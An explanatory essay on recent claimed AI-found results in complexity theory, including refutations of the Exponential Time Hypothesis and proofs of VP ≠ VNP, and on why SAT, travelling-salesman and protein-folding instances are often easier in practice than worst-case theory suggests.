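OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted another the next day. Both algorithms count a formula's satisfying assignments, which is more than a refutation requires, because ETH is only about deciding whether one exists. Apart from polynomial factors, the running time is 2^O(n log log n / √log n), with an unstated constant in the exponent. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c.

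According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains OpenAI's main method, which exploits the fact that counting a formula's solutions takes much less computation when the formula splits into independent parts. Suppose 100 variables fell into two groups of 50, and no clause linked the groups. An algorithm could count the solutions for each group and multiply the counts, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, because many clauses link the groups however the variables are divided. OpenAI's algorithm therefore constructs a family of altered formulas,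 one for each value of a number T. The formula at T = 0 is the original, and the formulas at certain other values nearly split.

Their example has two clauses, "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight possible assignments of true or false to A, B and C satisfy both. This number can also be found by algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) equals 1 when an assignment satisfies the clause "x or y" and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two clauses' values for each assignment and adding the eight products gives 5.

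We now replace B in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)B + TC, and the sum becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause is "C or C", which no longer mentions B, so we can count the solutions of each clause separately. "A or B" has three and "C or C" has one, so the product is 3. The slope is −2 because only the two assignments with B true and C false change their score as T varies, each at a rate of −1. Following the line back from 3 at T = 1 gives 5 at T = 0, which is the answer.

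For a large formula the algorithm does this on a grander scale:

1. It sparsifies the formula and replaces variables that occur often with linked copies, until each variable occurs at most three times.
2. It makes the clauses read blends that depend on T. The total is then a polynomial in T, and its value at T = 0 is the number of solutions.
3. At chosen values of T, the variables form groups whose clauses depend on other groups only through a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. The algorithm goes through every combination of summary values, and for each one counts the groups separately and multiplies.
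4. It also computes slopes and higher rates of change at those values, because each of these saves another value of T.
5. It reconstructs the polynomial and reads off its value at T = 0.

Reducing one kind of work increases another. Large groups take longer to count, small groups need more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change, which take a lot of computation because they mix the groups together again. OpenAI's construction keeps all three manageable while the number of groups grows without limit, roughly like √log n divided by a smaller correction, so each group becomes an ever smaller fraction of the variables. An appendix to OpenAI's paper contains a proof of the slightly better bound quoted above by another method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

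Anthropic's algorithm works recursively on such a network. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes K, which doubles log K, and multiplies the exponent in the running time by about 1/√2. The exponent therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√(log K), which is why the running time contains a square root.

Both papers come with proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH, according to Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but a person still has to check that the statement is the right one. Szeider checked OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it expresses the intended result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali quickly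 posted simpler proofs. In late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit themselves with the proof's main ideas.

### What the refutation bought

The algorithm was no help with formulas of practical size. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then for a million variables log n is about 19.9, and the fraction (log log n)/√(log n) is about 4.32/4.46, or 0.97. The algorithm would then need about 2^(970,000) steps instead of 2^(1,000,000), and the smaller number still has more than 290,000 digits. Between 16 and 65,536 variables, the fraction is above 1 and the bound is worse than brute force. The bound would fall below PPSZ's 1.307ⁿ only beyond about 10¹⁶⁸ variables, and the observable universe has only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

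Assuming a constant of 1 is also generous. Using natural logarithms, Dias and Lima calculate that OpenAI's general bound improves on brute force only above 10³² variables if the constant is 2, and only above 10³⁵¹⁷ if it is 10.

Szeider uses the paper's own parameters, rather than a guessed constant, to calculate how many variables an input needs before OpenAI's algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the main method, the threshold is about 2^(10^10) variables, a number with three billion digits. The algorithm therefore tries every assignment on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

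The table lists the thresholds. The last two rows come from *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, which improves Anthropic's method and compares it with the best older algorithms rather than with brute force.

| Algorithm | Milestone | Approximate size needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main method | stops being exhaustive search | 2^(10^10) variables |
| OpenAI, appendix | stops being exhaustive search | 2^131071 variables and clauses |
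| OpenAI, appendix, few clauses per variable | proved bound beats brute force | 2^(10^9) variables and clauses |
| Anthropic, improved, as many clauses as variables | beats the best older counting methods | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic, improved, any 3-SAT formula | beats the best older methods | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

Improvements have already cut these sizes, with the one in the fourth row falling from 2^33858 to 2^420. But the same paper proves, under its simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's recursion gains anything for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so a usable method would need a different idea. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method used in today's practical 3-SAT programs.

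### Problems that gained nothing

Fortnow also stresses that the refutation gives nothing new, even in theory, for subset sum or the travelling salesman problem, the search for a shortest round trip. Both are in NP, so they can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation adds too many variables. For a trip through 100 cities, the obvious translation needs 10,000 variables, one for each pairing of a city with a position in the trip. The best direct algorithm takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, so a 3-SAT algorithm would have to divide the exponent by 100 to match it. With 1,000 cities it would have to divide the exponent by 1,000, but the new savings grow only about as fast as √log n.

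Even a much more compact translation can be too large. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* explains that a natural translation of the connected variants mentioned in the previous section uses about n log n variables. The extra factor of log n outweighs the √log n that the new algorithms save. A subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any positive power of n, even n^0.01, and the new bound is far from this.

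If ETH is refuted, a theorem of the form "if ETH holds, this problem is hard" remains correct but no longer gives a reason to believe that the problem is hard. The problem may still be hard. For example, refuting SETH would remove its support for the quadratic barrier for edit distance, but would not provide a faster way to compare texts.

Some conclusions drawn from the assumption did turn out to be false, including the one that independent set takes exponential time. Another was that there is no subexponential algorithm for cluster editing, the problem of turning a graph into separate, fully linked clusters by adding or removing at most k edges. Researchers had conjectured that such an algorithm existed, and others had then ruled it out by assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows that the conjecture was right.

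Many of the other lower bounds can be recovered in slightly weaker form from a different assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose using the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^c for every such c. For example, ETH ruled out finding the exact shortest round trip through n points on a flat map in time 2^o(√n), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49).

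The replacement is another unproved conjecture, and what happened in October is a reason to trust it less than people trusted ETH in September. Some evidence supports it, because researchers who have analysed the new methods keep finding limits on them. For instance, Dias and Lima show that the basic form of the T method needs at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some positive c, on most random formulas with more than three clauses per variable, so at least that form cannot lead to P = NP.

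### A conjecture that turned out true

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP differs from VNP, and OpenAI released its own a few hours later. This question is the algebraic analogue of P versus NP from the first section, and it concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both add up every product that takes one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign.

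The minus signs make the determinant far easier to compute than the permanent. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but the elimination method taught in algebra courses finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. The same operation can change the permanent, and the best known methods for computing it take about 2ⁿ steps for an n × n table. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

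Valiant asked whether the permanent is also hard for algebraic circuits, which build a polynomial from variables and constants using only addition and multiplication. As Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the class VP contains the families of polynomials that have polynomial degree and that circuits of polynomial size can compute. The class VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The determinant is in VP and the permanent is in VNP. The two classes are equal only if the permanent is also in VP (setting aside number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant).

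Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. OpenAI's proof gives a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), which eventually exceeds every polynomial because the exponent grows without limit. But the exponent grows very slowly. If c were 1, the bound for a table with a million rows would be about n^2.7, which is less than the n³ steps that elimination takes for the determinant. Like the October theorem, the November one is therefore asymptotic, and by itself it does not show that any permanent of practical size is hard.

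The proof splits into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalisation, the method also used to prove the halting problem undecidable and to prove the time hierarchy theorem. The argument does not carry over to P versus NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation. For example, a computer can test whether an algebraic circuit always yields zero by evaluating it at random points, since a non-zero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at a random point. Random testing does not settle the corresponding question about logical formulas, whether a formula is false for every assignment, which is as hard as 3-SAT. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP still needs new methods, according to a Chinese news report (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

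### Why nobody has proved P ≠ NP

The question was still open as of 3 December 2026, according to Fortnow in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Two theorems explain why the usual approaches fail.

The first obstacle is relativisation. A diagonal argument runs programs and reverses their answers without looking at how they work. The same argument would still work if every program could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed kind in one step. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that P equals NP with some oracles and differs from it with others. For the first case, they used an oracle that can solve every problem in either class. The second case can be illustrated by an oracle that recognises secret passwords, with at most one valid password of each length. Anyone who has the password of length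 n can confirm it with one question, so whether such a password exists is a question in NP. A program that has to search for it may need 2ⁿ questions. A proof of P ≠ NP therefore cannot work with every oracle, because P equals NP with the first kind.

The second obstacle, the natural proofs barrier, affects attempts to show that some problem in NP needs large circuits of logic gates. Researchers typically look for a property that most functions have, that no function with a small circuit has, and that is easy to recognise from a function's complete table of values. They then try to show that the problem has this property. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich pointed out in the 1990s that such a property could be used to break codes. Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom functions exist, which have small circuits but which nobody can efficiently tell apart from random ones. The property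 would tell them apart, since most random functions have it and no pseudorandom function does. So if strong enough cryptography is secure, which is itself a hardness assumption, no proof of this type exists.

Neither theorem implies that P ≠ NP is unprovable. Computational Complexity mentions a celebrated theorem about interactive proofs whose argument fails when oracles are added. Aaronson thinks diagonalisation lets the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid the natural-proofs obstacle, presumably because it singles out one function and doesn't rely on a property that most functions share.

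Fortnow believes that P differs from NP but expects no proof within a lifetime, "by man or machine". The proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of the weights in a neural network, and researchers have no good approach to that. A reader commented on the post that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, and that the same objection could once have been raised about Kepler's conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, whose proof had to rule out every denser arrangement.

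Fortnow's 2016 forecast about SETH was a reasonable expert judgement, but it held for only ten years. However, AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems that OpenAI gave it for the early October release, and VP ≠ VNP was the easier question. It seems hard to predict the timing with confidence.

Experts are much more confident about the answer. Aaronson put the probability of P ≠ NP at 97%, lowered it to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. These small changes seem about right, because ETH was a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and a running time of 2^(n/√log n) still grows far faster than any polynomial. But the probabilities are one specialist's judgement, and nobody can check them against a track record on similar questions.

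### What P = NP would give

A computer with a fast algorithm for 3-SAT could find the best timetable or chip layout as easily as it can check one. It could prove any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof, since checking a formal proof is mechanical. It could also break most of the encryption on the internet, because anyone who guesses a secret key can quickly test it against the public one. Fortnow hopes such an algorithm would help cure diseases. His co-blogger William Gasarch doubts in a comment that civilisation would get through the period of broken encryption in good shape.

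AI may already provide some of what P = NP would. In early November Fortnow asked what, besides breaking codes, P = NP would let people do that they cannot do by other means, and noted that examples are running out. A month later he still thought P = NP would speed up progress on hard problems.

P = NP alone would not guarantee any of these benefits, because a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) traces the difficulty to 1965, when Jack Edmonds wanted to call an algorithm efficient but found no suitable definition. Complexity theory settled on polynomial time, which allows any fixed exponent. A 3-SAT algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would prove that P = NP, but it would not become faster than PPSZ until about 3,000 variables, where both would need about 10³⁴⁸ steps.

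A large constant factor can also make a polynomial-time algorithm unusable. In 1973 Levin described a method that runs every possible program in turn, gives shorter programs more time, and checks whatever they print. If P = NP, this method finds a solution to every satisfiable 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. But if the shortest fast program is 1,000 bits long, the search multiplies its running time by about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹. So even if P = NP, Levin's method could be too slow for anyone ever to use.

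Even a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would not remove limits that do not depend on P ≠ NP, such as the undecidability of the halting problem. It would also need a fully specified problem. It could find the best staff rota for a hospital given next week's admissions, but someone would still have to forecast those admissions.

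## Are the problems met in practice easier than the worst case?

Many problems met in practice are much easier than the worst case. Programs routinely solve logic formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, and mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through more than 100,000 stops, although both problems are NP-hard. These results don't contradict the worst-case theorems, but they weaken the argument that hardness limits what any intelligence can do, at least for the kinds of problem where practical methods work. Researchers only partly understand why these methods work, so it is hard to say how far their success will extend.

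### How a SAT solver works

SAT is 3-SAT with clauses of any length. Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in the 1990s. CDCL is a branching method, which gives one variable a value and searches on from there. According to *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024), the fastest programs of the 1990s used local search, which changes a complete assignment one variable at a time. Branching programs have been ahead since the early 2000s.

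Here is a formula with five variables and four clauses:

1. not A or not C or D
2. not C or E
3. not D or not E
4. not B or C or D

A CDCL solver could handle it like this:

- Guess: The solver sets A to true. Every clause still has at least two open items, so nothing follows. It sets B to true, and again nothing follows. Then it sets C to true.
- Propagate: With A and C true, clause 1 can hold only if D is true, and clause 2 can hold only if E is true. The solver sets both.
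- Meet a conflict: Clause 3 now fails, because D and E are both true.
- Learn a clause: The solver traces the failure back. E was true because of C, and D was true because of A and C together. So A and C cannot both be true, whatever B is. The solver adds a fifth clause, "not A or not C".
- Jump back: The conflict did not depend on B, so the solver undoes its guesses about both C and B and keeps only A. The new clause immediately makes C false.

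The solver then guesses again that B is true. Clause 4 makes D true, clause 3 makes E false, and every clause holds.

The learned clause follows from the first three, so it removes no solutions, but it excludes eight of the 32 possible assignments at once. A simpler search would only have changed C to false and kept B true. If it later tried B false, it could run into the same conflict between A and C again. In a large formula, where a conflict may depend on only a few of thousands of guesses, learning can avoid much repeated work.

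If a conflict occurs when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution. The learned clauses, listed in order, then form a proof that a separate program can check. Among other optimisations, real solvers track only two items in each clause, so most clauses need no attention after a guess. They also give priority to variables that appeared in recent conflicts, and often restart the search while keeping the learned clauses.

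### What solvers can and cannot solve

Formulas that come from verifying chips and software often have hundreds of thousands of variables, and some have millions. The annual SAT Competition tests solvers on a mixture of these and other formulas. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas et al., 2025) reports that the best sequential solver, which runs on a single processor core, solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, and the best parallel solver solved 337 within 1,000 seconds each. For 62 of the 400, the organisers did not know beforehand whether a solution existed. Some formulas were so big that solvers ran into memory problems just reading them in.

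The 2026 winners' results, from SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a research group's news page, give an idea of how much extra hardware helps.

| Track | Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The 800-core run had up to five times as much total processor time per formula as the 32-core run and solved one more formula. The comparison is imprecise because some of that time goes into coordinating the cores, but the result is roughly what one would expect if the remaining formulas were exponentially hard for CDCL.

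Better software has helped more. The solver developer Armin Biere tested past winning solvers on the 2022 competition formulas, using the same machines throughout. A winner from 2016 solved 237 formulas, and one from 2021 solved 284. The SAT Competition (2026) organisers say that many problems that seemed out of reach a decade ago are now routine.

The failure rates probably overstate how often solvers fail in ordinary use, because organisers look for challenging formulas. In a related contest, for formulas whose constraints can give variables different weights, the organisers limited the number of easy instances one year because solvers had finished many of the previous year's instances very quickly, according to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection*.

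CDCL can fail even on small formulas, such as one stating that 21 pigeons sit in 20 holes with no two in the same hole. This formula needs only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and a person can see immediately that it has no solution. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the form of reasoning by which CDCL learns clauses, needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas. A program can avoid this by using the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable, so it doesn't have to try each one. The winners of the 2026 sequential and parallel tracks both used Satsuma, a tool that exploits such symmetries. Haken's theorem is therefore a limit on resolution and not on intelligence in general, since formulas that are hard for one method can be easy for another.

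Vassilevska Williams and Williams note that some practical instances also make solvers run in exponential time. Random formulas and formulas that encode the task of breaking a cipher are harder still for their size, and nobody has found a trick like Satsuma's that works on them in general.

### The shortest round trip through 109,399 stars

The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, can be solved for 22 cities in a couple of seconds, despite its reputation for being hopeless. A method from the 1960s builds up the best partial routes for every subset of cities and needs only about two billion steps. Brute force would take about 800 years at a billion routes a second, because there are 21!/2 different round trips, or 2.6 × 10¹⁹. In a talk abstract posted by the IBS Discrete Mathematics Group, the mathematician William Cook quotes a newspaper's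 statement that finding the best route between 22 cities would take 1,000 years, which is about right for brute force.

Cook and colleagues solve far larger instances by combining search with linear programming. They start with a good tour found by a heuristic program and try to prove that no shorter one exists. A real tour assigns each road a 1 if it uses the road and a 0 if it doesn't. The linear program relaxes this by allowing any number between 0 and 1, and requires only that the numbers on the roads at each city add up to 2. Every real tour meets this requirement, so the length of the shortest relaxed solution is a lower bound on the length of any tour. If the relaxed solution breaks up into separate loops, the program adds constraints, called cuts, that force each loop to connect to the rest, and solves again. When new cuts stop helping, the program picks a road and considers tours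 that use it separately from tours that don't. The proof is complete when the lower bound reaches the length of the known tour.

In 2005 and 2006 this method found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip, using about 136 years of processor time spread over many computers. University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes this as the largest solved instance. The group has since solved an instance with 109,399 stars, although it attaches caveats to calling that a record (University of Waterloo, *hyg109399*). Another recent solution is the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, based on 3.4 billion walking times between pairs of bars (University of Waterloo, *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*).

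| Stops | Number | Result | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean mountain peaks | 383 | shortest tour | 0.88 seconds |
| Pubs in the United Kingdom | 49,687 | shortest tour | 250 years |
| Points on a chip | 85,900 | shortest tour | about 136 years |
| Stars in a combined catalogue | 109,399 | shortest tour | 128 days |

The first row, from the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*, is perhaps the most relevant to ordinary planning. There are roughly 10⁸²² possible tours of the 383 peaks, and a desktop computer found the shortest in less than a second. The number of stops alone is a poor guide to how hard a tour is to solve. The pub tour in the second row, taken from the University of Waterloo's page on it, took about 700 times as much processor time as the star tour in the last row, with fewer than half as many stops.

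For bigger instances, the same linear-programming bounds can prove that a tour is nearly the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *265,637,087 Stars* reports a tour of 3,687,253,489 parsecs through that many stars and proves that no tour is shorter than 3,686,403,414.5 parsecs. The reported tour is therefore at most 0.023% longer than the shortest one. To prove the bound, Google used 1,000 computers to solve a linear program with about 3.5 billion variables.

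The computation produced a guarantee of 0.023% for this set, even though there is no general guarantee for arbitrary distances. But nobody could have promised that figure before running the computation.

### Which features make an instance easy?

One explanation is that some large formulas have a small set of variables called a backdoor. Once a solver gives these variables the right values, it can work out the rest by simple propagation, without further guessing. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman reported in 2003 that a logistics-planning formula with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of only 12. Those 12 variables can be set in 4,096 ways, compared with 2⁶⁷⁸³ for the whole formula.

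A solver still has to find the backdoor, and that formula has about 10³⁷ sets of 12 variables, too many to try one by one. The rules that solvers use to choose variables often seem to lead them to small backdoors, but researchers usually measure a backdoor only after solving the formula. Small backdoors are therefore much more useful for explaining why a formula was easy than for predicting which formulas will be easy.

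Many industrial formulas also have community structure. If each variable is a vertex in a graph, and two variables are linked when they share a clause, the graph falls into groups with many links inside them and few between them, probably because engineers design chips and programs in modules. Zack Newsham and colleagues found in 2014 that the strength of this grouping, together with the number of groups, predicted the running time of CDCL solvers on industrial formulas better than the numbers of variables and clauses did.

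That is a correlation, and there is a good argument that community structure can't be the whole explanation. Adding thousands of small, separate, easy formulas to a hard one gives the combined graph excellent community structure, but the result is as hard to solve as the original. Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia made this precise in 2016 by proving that SAT remains NP-hard when restricted to formulas with good community structure. They also proved that CDCL needs exponential time on most formulas from one random model meant to imitate industrial ones.

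Low treewidth guarantees that a formula can be solved quickly. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and a formula's graph links the variables that share a clause. If the variables form a row in which clauses link only neighbours, a program can go along the row and record, at each variable, only which of its two values are compatible with the clauses so far. For a graph of treewidth w, a similar method keeps track of about w variables at a time, so the running time is roughly 2ʷ times the number of variables. With a million variables, a treewidth of 10 requires about a billion steps, or one second, while a treewidth of 100 requires about 10³⁶ steps, too many for any existing computer.

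Some practical problems do have low treewidth. A compiler, which translates source code for a processor, has to assign variables to a small number of registers, which is a form of graph colouring. As with timetables, good approximate colourings are NP-hard to find for general graphs. But Mikkel Thorup proved in 1998 that programs without unrestricted jumps have control-flow graphs of treewidth at most 6, so a compiler can quickly find an assignment that uses at most four times the minimum number of registers. Low treewidth explains less of the success of SAT solvers, because many of the large industrial formulas they solve appear to have a treewidth far too high for the guarantee to matter.

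### The simplex method and smoothed analysis

Smoothed analysis offers a different kind of explanation, that the worst inputs may stop being hard when a little noise is added. The standard example is the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 for linear programming. Linear programming means finding the best value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums. A bakery dividing limited flour, oven time and labour between bread and cake faces a linear program with two variables. The permitted plans form a polygon in the bakery's case and a polyhedron in higher dimensions, and if an optimum exists, some corner is optimal. The simplex method starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better.

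Dantzig thought one might expect the simplex method to be slow. *Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?*, by Ziegler, quotes a 1963 passage in which Dantzig says there could be "considerable wandering on the outside edges" before the method reached the best corner. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a squashed cube on which Dantzig's version of the method visits every corner, about 10¹⁵ of them in 50 dimensions. Yet on real problems the number of steps is usually only a small multiple of the number of constraints.

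Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained much of this gap in 2001. They supposed that an adversary picks the worst possible linear program and random noise then slightly changes each number in the constraints. If those numbers have size at most 1 before the noise is added, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then the expected number of steps of one version of the simplex method is at most a polynomial in the size of the program and 1/σ. So most linear programs very close to the Klee–Minty cube are easy. In 2025, Eleonore Bach and Sophie Huiberts proved a better bound, which grows only about tenfold when σ is divided by 100.

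The theorem fits real data imperfectly. Prices and capacities contain errors, but most entries in a large linear program are exactly zero. For instance, the entry for the amount of icing in bread is zero. Random noise would turn those zeros into small non-zero numbers, and the program would no longer resemble a real one. In *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts (2026) writes that the simplex method is still much faster than theory can explain, and describes new guarantees based on assumptions from the manuals of actual software.

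The simplex method moves along the edges of a polyhedron, and a pivot rule decides which edge to follow. Disser, Loho and colleagues describe the search for a pivot rule that takes only polynomially many steps on every input as one of the most important unsolved problems in mathematical optimisation. Such a rule can exist only if there is always a short path to follow. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch conjectured that on a polyhedron with n flat sides in d dimensions, any two corners are at most n − d edges apart. A cube meets this limit exactly, since it has six sides in three dimensions and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the distance is always at most some polynomial in n and d, remained open.

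On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026), who led an online collaboration on the question in 2010, describes the polyhedra involved in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. They have d dimensions and 2d sides, and for any fixed exponent k, some of them have two corners more than d^k edges apart. Simplex methods move from corner to corner along edges, so one that starts at one of those corners and has to reach the other needs more than polynomially many steps, whichever edges it chooses.

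Some version of the simplex method could still be fast on every input. Huiberts points out in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture rules out only versions that visit exact corners of the original polyhedron. Real software often shifts the constraints slightly before it starts, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time. The disproof also has limited practical importance because the smallest polyhedron it constructs apparently has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

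The same day, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan had shown in 1979 that linear programming is in P, but the number of arithmetic operations his method needs can grow with the number of digits in the data. Writing every price to 100 digits instead of ten could require more operations, as well as more work for each one. The number of operations the new algorithm needs depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Kalai mentions a third result, a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal play in a class of two-player games with chance moves. Existing software already solves most linear programs quickly, so the gain from the new linear programming algorithm seems mainly theoretical for now.

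The simplex method's success doesn't show that an NP-hard problem can be easy in practice, because linear programming is in P. Noise makes some NP-hard problems easier but not others. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2004 that, for a large class of problems made up of yes-or-no choices, noise makes the worst case easy only if the problem is already easy when all its numbers are small. Knapsack meets this condition, which is why the rounding method described earlier works on it. The travelling salesman problem doesn't, because it is NP-hard even when every distance is either 1 or 2. Noise that changes each tour's length by less than half a unit can't turn a longer tour into the shortest one, so a fast method for noisy distances would also solve the original problem. Noise in the distances therefore can't explain the record tours.

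### Does protein folding refute the theorem?

Protein folding is a common example in this debate. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, on which its function depends. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a chain cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

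Computer scientists have proved that simplified versions of the protein-folding problem are NP-hard. In the best-known version, a protein is a string of beads of two kinds, one of which avoids water. The string lies on a grid without crossing itself, and the task is to find the arrangement that puts the most pairs of water-avoiding beads next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that this is NP-hard on a cubic grid.

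In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. By 2022 its public database held more than 200 million predicted structures. If folding is NP-hard, how do proteins fold, and how does AlphaFold predict their shapes?

The theorem covers every possible string of beads, but living things use only a very small and unusual selection of chains. A protein that folds slowly or into the wrong shape is useless or harmful, so natural selection tends to remove it. Most random chains probably would not fold into a stable shape. As a rough indication of how rare useful chains are, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated in 2001 that only about one in 10¹¹ random chains of 80 amino acids binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy.

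Natural proteins do not always find the arrangement with the lowest energy, which is the goal in the NP-hard problem. Alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme, is less stable in its working shape than unfolded. It reaches that shape with the help of an extra piece of chain, which it later cuts off. Researchers estimated that without this piece, it would take about 1,800 years for half of the molecules to fold.

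AlphaFold solves a different problem again. DeepMind trained it on the measured structures of well over 100,000 proteins, and it also compares a new protein with its evolutionary relatives. Amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to change together during evolution, so these comparisons reveal a lot about the shape. AlphaFold is not guaranteed to find the lowest-energy shape. In 2021 it made confident predictions for about 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, and some of the rest have no fixed shape to predict.

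The theorem still holds, but it was a poor guide to what would be possible, because it is about all chains in a simplified model rather than the chains that biologists care about. Someone who had argued in 2000 that no intelligence could predict protein structures because the problem is NP-hard would have been proved wrong within about 20 years.

### Does anyone still need P = NP?

Lance Fortnow thinks that successes like these have already delivered much of what people once hoped to get from a proof that P = NP. In a 2022 article he used the name "Optiland" for a world with most of the benefits of P = NP in which cryptography still works. At the time, he thought a system that could fill in and check the details of his own proofs was a long way off. In November 2026, after AI systems had begun to prove major theorems, he wrote in Computational Complexity that he had failed to imagine AI finding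 the proofs themselves within five years. He therefore thinks that few real-world problems besides codebreaking still need P = NP.

If Fortnow is right, NP-hardness is a weak basis for claiming a general limit on what a very capable reasoner could achieve. But there are at least two reasons to be careful about his observation.

One reason the problems met in practice look easy is that people mostly pose problems they can solve. Engineers divide a chip into modules partly so that their tools can check it. Planners simplify models that take too long to solve, and a company is unlikely to build its business around an optimisation that nobody can carry out. The problems people work on today will therefore look easier than the problems whose solutions would be valuable. The lower bound for the star tour shows that the tour can be shortened by at most 0.023%, but for many designs and schedules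 nobody has a tight bound, so a much better solution might exist without anyone knowing.

This selection effect only partly supports the argument for a ceiling, because a planner with many possible routes to a goal can also choose those that involve easy problems. The planner loses that choice when someone else sets the problem and wants it to be hard, as a cipher designer does.

The other reason is that no theory yet predicts which instances will be easy. CRIL's competition organisers found it difficult even to define an easy instance, because how easy an instance is depends on the algorithm. Of the features above, small backdoors are hard to find beforehand, community structure does not guarantee that an instance is easy, and low treewidth is absent from many formulas that solvers handle well.

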